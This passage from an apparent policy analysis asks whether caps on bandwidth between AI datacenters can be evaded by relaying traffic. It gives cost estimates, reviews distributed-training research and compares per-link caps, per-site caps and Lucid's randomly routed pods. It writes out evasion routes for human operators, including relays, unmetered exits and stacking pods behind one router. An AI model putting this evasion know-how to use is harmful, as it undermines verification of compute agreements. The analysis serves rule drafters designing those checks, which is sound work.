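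Exchange ports are cheap. France-IX's *2026 peering prices* (2026) lists a 400-gigabit port at €400 a month after an initial fee of €3,000, with a separate charge for subscribed bandwidth. Four of these ports could carry 1.6 terabits per second each way. If the agreement caps the link between a site and the exchange, the exchange adds only c to the reachable bandwidth. If it caps only links between datacenters, the ports are the only limit. The same is true of carriers.

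### Carriers and leased lines

A site can also buy IP transit, a service in which a carrier delivers the site's traffic to any address on the internet. The carrier and any others it hands the traffic to act as the relay. International internet links had a combined capacity of 2,259 terabits per second in mid-2026, up 23 percent in a year, according to an analysis for the telecoms research firm TeleGeography (Brodsky 2026, *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps*). The running example would use less than 0.1 percent of that in each direction, though any single route has far less capacity than the total.

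The largest ports in common use carry 400 gigabits per second. Boudreau's *IP Transit Pricing in 2026* (2026) reports that their median price in the main cities of the United States and Europe is $0.08 a month for each megabit per second. At that price, four ports, enough for 1.6 terabits per second, would cost $128,000 a month at each site. Prices for 100-gigabit ports fell by 17 percent a year between 2023 and 2026, and the cheapest offers are now $0.03. Prices also vary greatly by location. TeleGeography's *IP Transit Pricing Trends in Asia* gives a median of $0.42 for a 100-gigabit port in Taipei and notes that carriers sell very few 400-gigabit ports in Asia.

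For a fixed route, an operator can lease a wavelength (one colour of light in a fibre), which typically carries 100 gigabits per second. TeleGeography's *The State of the Network* (2026) gives monthly prices at the end of 2024 of $12,000 between Miami and São Paulo and $32,272 between Johannesburg and London. The Johannesburg–London price was 5.9 times the London–New York price, which works out to about $5,500 for the latter. These prices exclude installation and the local connection to each building. Shah and Blier regard the local connection as the main bottleneck because it is expensive and often has to cross a city.

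There are enough carriers to relay traffic even under a fairly tight cap. TeleGeography tracks more than 460 network providers, so 159 relays is plausible, although few of them will serve any particular pair of sites, and many share cables.

A small number of companies own much of the long-distance capacity. *Connecting the AI Revolution* (Mauldin, 2026) reports that content, cloud and AI companies accounted for 75 percent of all international capacity in use in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic are building private networks between their most important datacenters but still rely on the large cloud companies for global reach. Such developers need another firm's agreement to relay traffic on a large scale, while Google, Microsoft or Amazon could use its own network.

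### Groups of small sites

An operator who can't find enough relays could set some up. Small datacenters below the agreement's threshold are natural candidates, since forwarding data takes a router and some ports but no AI chips. A chain of relays adds only one route, however many relays are in it.

The price of ports hardly discourages relaying. FDCServers, a hosting company, advertises unlimited transit from $499 a month at 10 gigabits per second and from $2,999 at 100. A relay that carries traffic both ways needs twice the cap in each direction, so it needs two ports that each run at the cap. At those prices, the ports for 15 relays under a cap of 100 gigabits per second would cost about $90,000 a month, and the ports for 159 relays under a cap of 10 gigabits per second would cost about $159,000. Cutting the cap to a tenth less than doubles the bill for ports, because smaller ports are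 cheaper. These figures use one company's starting prices and exclude the routers, the buildings and the capacity at A and B.

Under a cap of 1 gigabit per second, the datacenters would need 1,599 relays to synchronize at every step. The relays' ports would cost about $800,000 a month, which a large developer could afford, but finding and running that many sites would take a lot of work. Under the same cap, the low-communication recipe needs seven relays, whose ports would cost about $3,500 a month.

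### The cost of relaying for 90 days

Suppose A and B train for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. Synchronizing at every step moves 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, for a total of 1.56 billion gigabytes. At $0.09 per gigabyte, AWS's highest list price for data sent to the internet in the United States, this costs

200 gigabytes × 7,776,000 seconds × $0.09 = $140 million

for each direction and each hop on which the operator pays egress. Sending 1 terabyte every 100 steps averages 1 gigabyte per second, so it costs 200 times less, or about $0.7 million.

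An actual customer would pay less. The AWS list price falls to $0.05 per gigabyte for traffic above 150 terabytes a month, and moving data between US regions costs about $0.02 per gigabyte, according to Security Boulevard's *AWS data transfer costs* (2026). AWS asks customers who send more than 500 terabytes a month to get in touch, according to its *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing*. Even the low-communication recipe would exceed that amount within six days, so this customer would probably negotiate a price with AWS.

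Some private links have no charge per gigabyte. Classmethod's *AWS Interconnect* lists AWS's share of a 10-gigabit link to another cloud at $12.33 an hour. The table compares these prices with those of transit and leased wavelengths over 90 days. The charges per gigabyte cover one direction, while the flat rates cover both. Transit requires a port at each site, so the total for A and B is twice the figure shown.

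| What the operator buys | Price | Synchronizing at every step | Synchronizing every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud egress, highest list price | $0.09 per gigabyte | $140 million | $0.7 million |
| Cloud egress, bulk list price | $0.05 per gigabyte | $78 million | $0.4 million |
| Transfer between US cloud regions | $0.02 per gigabyte | $31 million | $0.16 million |
| Flat-rate link between clouds, AWS's share | $12.33 an hour for 10 gigabits per second | $4.3 million | $27,000 |
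| Wholesale transit, one site | $0.07 to $0.08 a month per megabit per second | $0.4 million | $2,100 |
| Leased wavelengths, London to New York | about $5,500 a month for 100 gigabits per second | $0.3 million | $16,000 |

Sending the same data costs more than 300 times as much through cloud egress at the highest list price as through wholesale transit at one site. The difference mostly reflects how cloud companies set prices rather than the cost of moving bits. An operator with its own buildings can buy at the wholesale rate, so $140 million is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

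At an assumed $2 an hour for each of the 200,000 chips at A and B, 90 days of training costs $864 million. Relaying every step in both directions through cloud regions at $0.09 would add about a third to that. The low-communication recipe would add less than 0.2 percent at the same price, so the cost of relaying would not deter developers who synchronize rarely from getting around a pairwise cap.

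## When relaying changes what can be trained

Relays matter only if a training method needs a bandwidth r greater than the direct link's cap c, and enough routes exist to supply the rest. To reach r, the two sites need r/c routes, rounded up, including the direct link. With fewer routes, they can still train together, but their chips spend part of the time waiting for the network.

### Three ranges

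Sites A and B need 1.6 terabits per second to synchronize at every step and 8 gigabits per second to synchronize every 100 steps. If the cap is above 1.6 terabits per second, the direct link is enough for either method. If it is between 8 gigabits and 1.6 terabits per second, the sites can synchronize every 100 steps over the direct link but need relays to synchronize at every step. Below 8 gigabits per second, they need relays for both.

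| Cap on each link | Relays needed to synchronize at every step | Relays needed to synchronize every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 terabits per second | 0 | 0 |
| 100 gigabits per second | 15 | 0 |
| 10 gigabits per second | 159 | 0 |
| 1 gigabit per second | 1,599 | 7 |
| 100 megabits per second | 15,999 | 79 |
| 10 megabits per second | 159,999 | 799 |

An operator can benefit from fewer relays than this. Under a cap of 1 gigabit per second, three relays give A and B 4 gigabits per second, enough for them to do as much work together as a single site. With five relays, they do 1.5 times as much work as one site.

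Relays also let the sites synchronize more often. At 1 byte per parameter under the same cap, A and B can exchange updates every 800 steps without a relay and still keep their chips busy. With seven relays they can exchange updates every 100 steps, and with 31 relays, every 25. More frequent exchanges generally help the model learn, so each relay has some value even to a developer who could train without relays.

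### How much bandwidth step-by-step training needs

The figure of 1.6 terabits per second assumes that the chips can keep computing throughout the exchange. If they have to stop, each step takes 20 seconds instead of 10, and the two sites together do no more work than one would alone.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* uses a much stricter standard. It describes a hypothetical training run that spreads 10 gigawatts of chips over 23 sites in the eastern United States, near gas power plants with spare capacity. A 4,800 km fibre network joins the sites in a ring. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and the sites synchronize after every batch, about every 5 seconds. Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for each exchange, so that training takes at most 5 percent longer even if computing stops during the exchange. Each link between neighbouring sites must then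 carry about 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second in each direction. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the datacenters.

By the same standard, A and B would need 32 terabits per second. So if their software is bad at computing and communicating at the same time, relays could still help them somewhat under a cap above 1.6 terabits per second.

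The 6 petabits per second also depends on connecting the sites in a ring. If a link joined every pair of the 23 sites, each link would need only about 0.5 petabits per second to finish the exchange in the same time. A cap of 1 petabit per second between any two sites would rule out the ring as designed, but a full mesh could still run at full speed.

NVIDIA has tested step-by-step synchronization over a long distance, using a model with 340 billion parameters. Its engineers first trained the model on 3,072 chips in Chicago, then divided the same number of chips evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The divided system ran at more than 96 percent of the single-site speed. Each site added up the gradients from its own chips and sent only the total to the other site, in pieces, while the chips kept computing. The test is good evidence about the effect of distance,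 but NVIDIA doesn't give the link's data rate, so it's hard to tell how low a cap would have to be to slow training.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) simulates training a model with 5 billion parameters at two datacenters, with 1 second of computing per step. The running example's arithmetic gives 80 gigabits per second for this case. At that rate, the simulated chips are busy about 75 percent of the time, and keeping them busy 95 percent of the time takes 113 gigabits per second. If the same proportions hold for A and B, they would need about 2.3 terabits per second to reach 95 percent.

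Without a cap, a developer can easily buy this much bandwidth. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a system that joins datacenters over 83 km of fibre at 136 terabits per second, 85 times what the running example needs.

*GeoTrain* (2026) suggests how training software would respond to a tighter limit. Its planner divides a model among three simulated sites with different chips. The simulated bandwidth between sites ranged from 0.5 to 100 gigabits per second. The planner put all the work at one site when bandwidth was low and began to use more than one as it rose. Once bandwidth was plentiful, communication no longer limited training. An operator behind a pairwise cap could use relays to move from training at one site to training across several.

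### How little bandwidth rare synchronization needs

The boundary at 8 gigabits per second is less certain, because it depends on how often the sites synchronize and how much they compress the data they exchange. Two results from 2026 imply quite different boundaries.

Decoupled DiLoCo exchanges one of the model's 24 parts at each step, and a program called a synchronizer merges the sites' updates without waiting for slow ones. The synchronizer runs on ordinary processors, so it could run in a relay building that has no AI chips.

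The Decoupled DiLoCo paper simulates eight datacenters training the 5-billion-parameter model, again with 1 second of computing per step. To keep the chips busy 95 percent of the time, step-by-step synchronization needs 198 gigabits per second. Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 gigabits per second at 16 bits per number, or 0.84 at 4 bits.

The team also did a real training run of a model with 12 billion parameters, with eight copies spread across four regions of the United States. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the regions were connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet connections between datacenters can roughly provide. Training was about as fast as with all the copies in one datacenter. When the team synchronized at every step over the same network, training was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The team calls this comparison somewhat contrived, since a company planning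 a large run would arrange more bandwidth in advance. But the comparison is realistic for a company subject to a pairwise cap, because it could not simply add bandwidth.

The models were about as good as those from ordinary training. After training on a trillion words or pieces of words, a 5-billion-parameter model trained as eight copies averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on vision benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for the standard method. Results were similar for models with up to 9 billion parameters.

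*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a larger model, with 72 billion parameters, and compressing the updates much more. Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained for 30 steps between exchanges. For every block of 4,096 numbers in an update, a participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Each block therefore took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction.

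The participants also add whatever they leave out of one update to the next, which seems essential to such heavy compression. When the Decoupled DiLoCo team rounded every number to 4 bits, a measure of the model's prediction error rose by only 0.09 percent. Rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent, which they found unacceptable.

Covenant-72B is competitive with models of similar size that companies trained in single datacenters, though those models are a few years old. It scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6, compared with 84.3 for LLaMA-2-70B. The comparison is rough because Meta trained on different data and used nearly twice as much text.

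Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds after 20 minutes of computing, with each participant limited to sending at 110 megabits per second and receiving at 500. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a compressed update is about 2 gigabytes. At those speeds, sending one takes 145 seconds and receiving 19 takes about 10 minutes. The times would roughly fit if the limits applied to each of a participant's eight chips. Because the reported limits don't match the times, the run is better evidence for the compression than for the bandwidth.

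Compression also saves less on downloads when many sites take part. Each participant in Covenant-72B downloads every other participant's update separately, because the sum of several compressed updates isn't as small as a single one. With 20 participants, compression cuts what each one sends 146-fold, but cuts what it receives only about 15-fold compared with an ordinary all-reduce. For A and B alone, the saving is 146-fold in both directions.

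Each participant uploaded its update to storage run by the internet company Cloudflare, and the others downloaded it from there. The participants had no direct links to each other, so Cloudflare was in effect the relay for the whole run, and a cap on direct links between participants would not have limited any traffic.

The table applies these settings to the running example. The number of relays differs by a factor of more than 90 under a cap of 10 megabits per second.

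| Settings | Steps between exchanges | Bits per parameter | Rate needed by A and B | Relays at a cap of 1 gigabit per second | Relays at a cap of 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits | 24 | 16 | 67 gigabits per second | 66 | 6,666 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits | 24 | 4 | 17 gigabits per second | 16 | 1,666 |
| Running example | 100 | 8 | 8 gigabits per second | 7 | 799 |
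| Covenant-72B | 30 | 0.22 | 0.7 gigabits per second | 0 | 72 |

With Covenant-72B's settings, a cap of 1 gigabit per second would not slow A and B even without relays. Nobody has published a trillion-parameter training run with these settings, so the last row is an extrapolation to a model about 14 times as large. Still, a drafter who wants to prevent training that synchronizes rarely can't safely assume that 1 gigabit per second is low enough.

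### What more bandwidth is worth

Rahman also estimated how much hardware a developer would need at different bandwidths, again with clusters of at most 16 H100-equivalents and up to about two years of training. The results below are for a run equivalent to 10²⁵ operations at a single site. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties at 10²⁵ operations.

| Bandwidth of each cluster | Clusters | Steps between exchanges | Efficiency | Hardware cost |
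|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 16 | 2 | 82% | $12.9 million |
| 300 megabits per second | 23 | 7 | 54% | $18.6 million |
| 100 megabits per second | 34 | 19 | 37% | $30.7 million |
| 30 megabits per second | 168 | 61 | 15% | $118.6 million |
| 10 megabits per second | 3,082 | 4 | 42% | $2.79 billion |

Efficiency here means how much the model learns from each operation, compared with training at one site. It doesn't count the time chips spend waiting. As bandwidth falls from 1 gigabit to 30 megabits per second, the developer synchronizes less often and buys more chips to make up for the lost learning. At 10 megabits per second this no longer works well, and the cheapest option is to spread each copy of the model over two clusters. The chips then spend nearly all their time waiting for the network, and each cluster performs about 1 percent of the operations it would at 1 gigabit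 per second.

The costs somewhat overstate the difference between the top and bottom rows, because the resulting models are not equally good. A small cluster has little memory, so the developer has to train a smaller-than-ideal model on more text. After Rahman's adjustment for this, the run at 1 gigabit per second is worth 5.7 × 10²⁴ operations and the run at 10 megabits per second is worth 9.5 × 10²⁴.

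The bandwidths in the table are for a cluster's whole internet connection, so the bottom row does not show the effect of a pairwise cap of 10 megabits per second. Under such a cap, each of 34 clusters could exchange 10 megabits per second with each of the 33 others, or 330 in total, without relays. That is more than the 100 megabits per second that the $30.7 million configuration needs. If the clusters divided their traffic evenly, a pairwise cap would slow that configuration only at about 3 megabits per second or lower.

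Rahman acknowledges that the simulation extrapolates results from models of at most 16 billion parameters to models 10 to 300 times larger, with up to 250 times as many copies. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a twentieth of the target in the table.

The upper rows are therefore more reliable than the bottom one. Training at 1 gigabit per second uses 16 copies, which is within the tested range, though the model is several times larger than those in the experiments. Training at 10 megabits per second uses 1,541 copies, each divided between two clusters. Rahman considers divided copies a particular source of uncertainty. If each copy is divided among eight clusters, under pessimistic assumptions about compression, the value of a run on 2,000 clusters falls by about half.

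Rahman makes some assumptions that favour the developer, such as that good text never runs out and that every cluster finishes its work on time. Other assumptions count against the developer, since the simulation generally assumes that methods perform worse beyond the scale at which researchers have tested them. Rahman concludes that developers could exceed the thresholds in existing and proposed rules, but that the exact figures are very uncertain above 10²⁶ operations. The ordering of the costs is more reliable than their size. More bandwidth makes the same run cheaper, and relays are one way to get more bandwidth.

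### Why extra hops add so little delay

A relay adds delay because it lengthens the route and adds equipment. Light in fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, and Epoch AI estimates that the switches at each site take 28 microseconds to convert the signal from light to electricity and back. One relay that lengthens the route by 5,000 km therefore adds about 25 milliseconds, nearly all of it from the distance.

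The added delay is negligible if A and B synchronize every 100 steps, since even a full second would be only 0.1 percent of the time between exchanges.

The delay is still small if the sites synchronize at every step. An all-reduce between two sites has two stages, so the detour adds about 50 milliseconds to a 10-second step, or 0.5 percent. It would matter more for a smaller model with shorter steps. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), a simulation study from the fibre manufacturer Corning, found that delay over tens to hundreds of kilometres can significantly reduce how much communication the chips can overlap with computing. But NVIDIA's test lost less than 4 percent with a 21-millisecond round trip, so good software can evidently avoid most of this loss, at least for a large model.

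Delay is a serious obstacle when sites have to exchange data many times within a step. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the calculations for each layer of a model and have to combine their results before the next layer can start. Suppose a model has 100 layers and the chips exchange results four times per layer. A detour that adds 25 milliseconds to each exchange then adds 10 seconds to a step, even if the chips exchange very little data. More relays would not help, because they add capacity without shortening the trip. NVIDIA keeps tensor parallelism inside each datacenter and uses only methods that tolerate delay better between sites.

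Pipeline parallelism, which places successive stages of a model at different sites, falls in between. Dividing a batch into small pieces can keep every stage busy, and the delay then mostly adds time at the beginning and end of the batch. In *GeoTrain*'s simulation, with 10 gigabits per second between sites, two planners both used two sites at delays of 10 milliseconds or less. At higher delays, one planner used only one site, while the other still found a workable split between two. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) finds that slow links leave later stages idle, and that choosing the path between regions carefully can avoid this. Relays give an operator more paths to choose from.

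Bandwidth can also be the main problem for exchanges within a step. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) describes a test in which machines divided long texts between them and exchanged intermediate results while processing them. At 300 megabits per second, training was more than 20 times slower than at 100 gigabits and would have taken over 150 days. With compressed exchanges, the model did about as well as one trained on the fast network. The model had only 800 million parameters, but the result suggests compression could eventually lower the bandwidth needed for these methods too.

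### Does rare synchronization make relays irrelevant?

A developer who can train over 2 to 5 gigabits per second does not need relays for joint training if the cap is between 8 gigabits and 1.6 terabits per second. A and B can already train together over the direct link, so even a perfect ban on relaying would not stop them. Someone who wants to prevent joint training would need to lower the cap before restricting relays.

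But when copies synchronize rarely, they drift apart, which makes training less efficient, and the loss grows with the number of copies. In its review of training over the internet, Epoch AI reports that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing power. If this trend continued, 10,000 copies would need six times as much computing as a single site. Rahman estimates larger losses. With 18 or 19 steps between exchanges, efficiency is about 80 percent for two copies, 60 percent for seven and 37 percent for 34.

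Google's results are better than either estimate, since eight copies did about as well as one. With 16 copies of a small model, the average vision score fell from 37.6 to 33.6, although the text score stayed the same. The team expects larger models and more training text to reduce such losses.

Other recent experiments have found larger drawbacks. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small model that reached a perplexity of 34.7 when trained across three supercomputers, compared with 28.2 when trained at one site. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) The supercomputers joined and left the run as their schedules allowed, so rare synchronization may explain only part of the gap. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes DiLoCo's exchanges as still heavy on bandwidth and easily disrupted by slow participants. It proposes letting the model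 copies agree only approximately.

For two sites, the loss is probably modest, between nothing and Rahman's 20 percent. Even so, relaying could be worth the money. The 90-day run at A and B uses $864 million of computing, so a loss of 1 percent costs $8.6 million. At wholesale prices, the ports at both sites and at 15 relays would cost about $1.1 million over the 90 days. A developer in the middle range would save money if synchronizing at every step recovered more than about 0.13 percent of the computing. Relaying both directions between US cloud regions at list prices would cost about $62 million, and would save money only if the developer recovered more than about 7 percent.

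Developers may also prefer to synchronize at every step because they know the method and it gives essentially the same model as training at one site. No one has published results on synchronizing rarely at the scale they would need. A million dollars' worth of ports is a small expense to avoid that risk in a run that costs hundreds of millions.

The argument against relays weakens as the cap gets stricter. A cap meant to stop joint training has to be below the bandwidth that rare synchronization needs, and under such a cap the developer must relay traffic, compress further or accept slower training. At 10 megabits per second, A and B would need 799 relays with the running example's settings, which few operators could arrange. With Covenant-72B's compression, they would need 72.

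## Counting all of a site's traffic instead of each link

A drafter could make relays useless by limiting the total traffic each site exchanges with the outside world, rather than repeatedly lowering the cap on each pair of sites and hoping that the operator runs out of relays.

The quantity to control is reachable bandwidth, the most a site can exchange with another site or a group of sites over all routes combined. If each link is capped at c and there are no relays, site A can exchange 3c with a group of three sites. A cap on a site's total traffic, written E below, applies separately to each direction.

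### Why relays can't get around a site total

The argument for a site total has three steps:

1. Every byte that travels from A to B has to leave A and enter B, whatever happens to it on the way.
2. A site total counts every byte that leaves A and every byte that enters B.
3. The rate from A to B therefore can't exceed A's outgoing limit or B's incoming limit, whichever is smaller.

Under a pairwise cap, the total capacity of the links leaving A grows with every relay the operator connects. A cap on the site's total traffic limits that capacity directly.

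If E is 100 gigabits per second, A and B need 160 seconds to exchange the running example's 2-terabyte update, whether they have no relays or 1,599.

The rule doesn't have to cover the relays. Carriers, cloud regions and internet exchanges can have links of any speed and forward any traffic, and an inspector only has to meter the covered sites. Even if a relay encrypts the data again, mixes it with other traffic or stores it overnight, the data is still counted when it enters B.

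### Pipes and hoses

Network engineers have long distinguished between limits on pairs of sites and limits on individual sites. *A Flexible Model for Resource Management in Virtual Private Networks* (Duffield, Goyal and colleagues, 1999) contrasted two ways for a company to buy capacity between its offices. The company could buy a "pipe" with a fixed bandwidth for each pair of offices, or a "hose" for each office, which fixes only the total traffic that the office may send and the total it may receive.

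In their example, a company has four sites. B, C and D each exchange up to 3 megabits per second with A, and up to 2 in total with the other two. The company therefore buys a hose of 9 megabits per second for A and hoses of 5 for the others, and can divide its traffic among the sites as it likes. The network provider can check the traffic where it enters the hose, without knowing where it is going.

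In the terms used by Duffield and colleagues, a pairwise cap limits "pipes" and a site-total cap limits "hoses". They wanted to guarantee capacity, whereas an agreement would restrict it, but the measurement is the same.

Facebook's *Network hose* (2021) describes how the company began planning the network between its datacenters this way. It had been forecasting traffic for every pair of datacenters, which became unmanageable as services moved around, so it switched to forecasting the total entering and leaving each one. For 100 sites, this replaces 9,900 one-way figures with 200. Counting each site's total traffic would save an inspector as much work.

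Totals are also steadier than the traffic between pairs. *Capacity-Efficient and Uncertainty-Resilient Backbone Network Planning with Hose* (Ahuja, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) measured traffic on Facebook's North American network during the busiest hour of each day for five weeks. The daily peaks of the site totals added up to 10 to 15 percent less than the peaks of the individual pairs, because different pairs are busy at different times. In one case, a caching service changed the region it fetched data from, which moved several terabits per second from one pair of regions to another but barely changed the total entering the receiving region. A tight cap on each pair would have blocked this ordinary change, while a cap on the receiving region's total would have allowed it.

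The same case also shows how much legitimate traffic a general-purpose datacenter can have. One service at one company moved more data between regions than A and B would have to exchange to synchronize at every step. A low site total is plausible only for sites that do little besides AI and keep storage and other services elsewhere.

### Exits without a meter

The argument fails if data can enter or leave the site without being counted, for example through a hidden fibre, over a wireless link or on a box of drives.

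Both sites need an unmetered connection to get around this limit. If A has a secret fibre to a relay but B's meters cover all its connections, B still can't receive more than E. This is only a modest obstacle for an operator who runs both sites.

A courier could carry a complete update on one drive, but with one trip a day the sites would synchronize only every 8,640 steps instead of every 100. Hidden cables and the definition of a site are more serious problems than drives. If the rule treats two distant buildings as one site, the cable between them is internal and nobody meters it.

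### Relays that add

A relay can't carry extra data past a site total, but it can reduce the amount of data that the sites need to send.

Suppose n sites each hold a full copy of the model, and an update has size M. In an ordinary all-reduce, each site sends 2(n − 1)M/n, so under a site total

synchronization time = 2(n − 1)M/(nE).

The time is M/E for two sites and approaches 2M/E as more sites join. A relay that adds the updates together, like the network Shah and Blier propose, keeps it at M/E for any number of sites.

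In *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation* (2019), Sapio, Canini and colleagues built such a relay from a programmable network switch. Each machine streams its update to the switch in small pieces, and the switch adds up matching pieces and sends the result to every machine. Training ran up to 5.5 times faster than with existing software, but most of that gain came from avoiding other overheads. The switch can reduce traffic by at most half. *NetReduce* (2020) gives the same limit for a similar system.

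Two sites gain nothing, because each already sends exactly one update's worth of data. *INC-MoE* (2026), which applies the technique to serving models, confirms this. It also points out that larger groups save time only if each site uploads one part of its update while downloading the finished total for another part.

The relay doesn't need special switches. Sapio and colleagues note that ordinary servers can achieve the same saving if the developer provides enough of them. The synchronizer in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* already acts as a relay, and the training sites normally don't exchange data directly.

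A drafter can allow for this by calculating with M/E instead of 2M/E. No relay can do better without further compression, because each site still has to send its own update and receive the result.

### Dividing the hardware among many sites

Splitting two sites into 20 makes synchronization ten times faster under a pairwise cap, but slower under a cap on each site's total traffic. With E at 100 gigabits per second, synchronization takes 160 seconds with two sites, 304 with 20 and 314 with 50. Each new site adds its own allowance, but it also has to send and receive a full update.

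This assumes that every site holds a complete copy of the model. An operator could instead arrange 50 sites into five groups of ten, with each site holding a tenth of the model. Each site then sends 320 gigabytes per step to synchronize its tenth with the four other sites that hold the same part. It also passes activations to the next site in its group and gradients back to the previous one. If the layers are as wide as Llama's and a batch has 16 million tokens, this adds about 210 gigabytes. Sending the total of 530 gigabytes takes 42 seconds, roughly a quarter of the time A and B need.

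So if every site has the same allowance, dividing the hardware among more sites can still help get around the cap. Making the allowance proportional to the number of chips fixes this. If A's 100,000 chips get 100 gigabits per second, a site with 4,000 chips gets 4 gigabits per second, and the same 530 gigabytes take almost 18 minutes.

A tight cap also closes the loophole on its own. Activations must be sent at every step, so a developer can't reduce this traffic by synchronizing rarely. At 8 gigabits per second per site, sending the 210 gigabytes alone would take 210 seconds for each 10 seconds of computing.

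### How much room do customers need?

The most serious objection to capping a site's total traffic is that the cap has to leave room for every customer's traffic, and the operator can use that room for training.

Published estimates of how much traffic customers need differ widely. The table scales the limits from Lucid Computing and from Scher and Thiergart, and Lucid's estimates of the traffic of a fully used rack, to a site of 100,000 chips. It also includes the limit of 100 kilobytes per second that *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests for a rack equivalent to about 100 H100 chips. The last column compares each total with what A and B need to synchronize every 100 steps.

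| Basis for the allowance | Total for 100,000 chips | Multiple of 8 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Lucid's limit for each rack | 1,389 gigabits per second | 174 |
| Lucid's estimate, incoming requests with many images | 333 to 667 gigabits per second | 42 to 83 |
| Lucid's estimate, incoming text | 56 to 67 gigabits per second | 7 to 8 |
| Lucid's estimate, outgoing text | 11 to 22 gigabits per second | 1.4 to 2.8 |
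| 100 kilobytes per second for each rack | 0.8 gigabits per second | 0.1 |
| Scher and Thiergart's limit | 0.8 gigabits per second | 0.1 |

If an agreement multiplied Lucid's limit by the number of racks, A and B could synchronize at every step at 87 percent of full speed. An allowance of 67 gigabits per second, enough for text alone, would prevent that, because each 10-second step would require an exchange of about four minutes, no matter how many relays the operator had. But that allowance is still about eight times what they would need to synchronize rarely.

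The two lowest allowances would slow rare synchronization to a tenth of full speed. They would not stop a developer who compresses as heavily as the Covenant-72B team did, because A and B would then need only 0.7 gigabits per second.

The estimates for text differ so much partly because they measure different things. Lucid's is deliberately generous. It starts with a rack reading 450,000 tokens per second, the most its chips can handle, and triples the traffic to allow for encryption, web formatting and repeated transmissions. The 100-kilobyte figure starts from an average. Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month in 2025 and had computing power equal to roughly 3 million H100 chips, which works out to about 20 kilobytes per second for each rack. Many of those chips were presumably training models or doing other work. A company-wide average is too low a guide for setting a limit, because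 the limit has to accommodate busy periods.

An agreement could reduce the slack by setting different limits for each direction. Joint training needs data to flow both ways, so a low limit in one direction is enough to restrict it. A site that serves text receives long documents and conversations but sends short answers, so its outgoing limit could be low. Lucid estimates outgoing text at 11 to 22 gigabits per second, and the answers without the overhead come to only 4.4. That is close to 4 gigabits per second, the rate below which A and B do less work together than one site could do alone. A site that generates video has the opposite pattern and could have a low incoming limit.

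Training at a single site hardly affects these totals. A batch of 16 million tokens is about 64 megabytes of text, so feeding one batch into a site every 10 seconds takes about 50 megabits per second.

The need to serve customers doesn't keep a developer from using a site's allowance for training, even though bandwidth used for synchronization can't also serve customers. Chips that are training don't serve customers, so their share of the allowance is available for synchronization. A large developer could serve customers from other sites and use the whole allowance at A and B for training.

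### Lucid's design

Lucid's design avoids part of this problem by capping each rack instead of the whole site, with the same allowance per chip. Under Lucid's limit, two sites of 100,000 chips could exchange a full update in 11.5 seconds if each site could pool its racks' allowances. If the 2,778 racks each held a copy of the model and had to stay within their own limits, an ordinary all-reduce would take 32,000 seconds, almost nine hours, because every rack would need the entire update but have only a tiny share of the site's bandwidth.

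In this design, operators divide their chips into pods, each just large enough to serve the biggest permitted model. Lucid's example is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips that serves a model with 6 trillion parameters. A device on the pod's only outside connection applies the limit in each direction, averaged over a minute. Inspectors use cameras, sealed enclosures and spot checks to make sure the pod has no other connections.

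A router then sends each incoming request to a random pod. Pods can't contact each other, and users can't choose which pod receives their next message. Answers go back to whoever sent the request.

Random routing makes relays much less useful. Computers outside the pods can collect data from any pod and share it freely, but they can only send it back in through the router, which sends it to a random pod. If only one of 100 pods can use a message, the sender needs about 100 attempts on average, and each failed attempt counts against another pod's allowance. Adding more relays doesn't help, because the last step is still random.

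Lucid claims that this would slow the secret training of a much larger model by a factor of at least 350. Its calculation uses a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times the size the pods are meant to serve:

1. Training such a model takes about 480 terabytes of memory. A pod has 30.5 terabytes, including slower memory, so at least 16 pods must share each copy.
2. Each token passes through the 16 stages and back, crossing between pods 30 times. Each crossing carries about 8 kilobytes, assuming fourfold compression.
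3. Without the limits, a pod could train on 12,000 tokens per second.
4. Only about one pod in 16 holds the stage that needs a given message, so random routing multiplies the traffic by 16.

The slowdown is therefore

12,000 × 30 × 8 kilobytes × 16 ÷ 125 megabytes per second ≈ 370,

which Lucid rounds down to 350. The calculation assumes that the developer can overlap computing and communication perfectly and never has a failure, so actual training would probably be slower. Lucid's central estimates range from 1,000 to 10,000.

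The result depends on assumptions that an operator might be able to break. If the operator chooses which pods are behind each router, it can put 100 pods that hold the same stage behind one router. Every random delivery is then useful, and the slowdown falls to about 25. Lucid recommends that auditors assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. Undeclared storage would also help the operator, because each pod could hold more of the model. Better compression or a higher limit would reduce the slowdown in proportion. At 10 gigabits per second per pod, the factor of 350 becomes 35.

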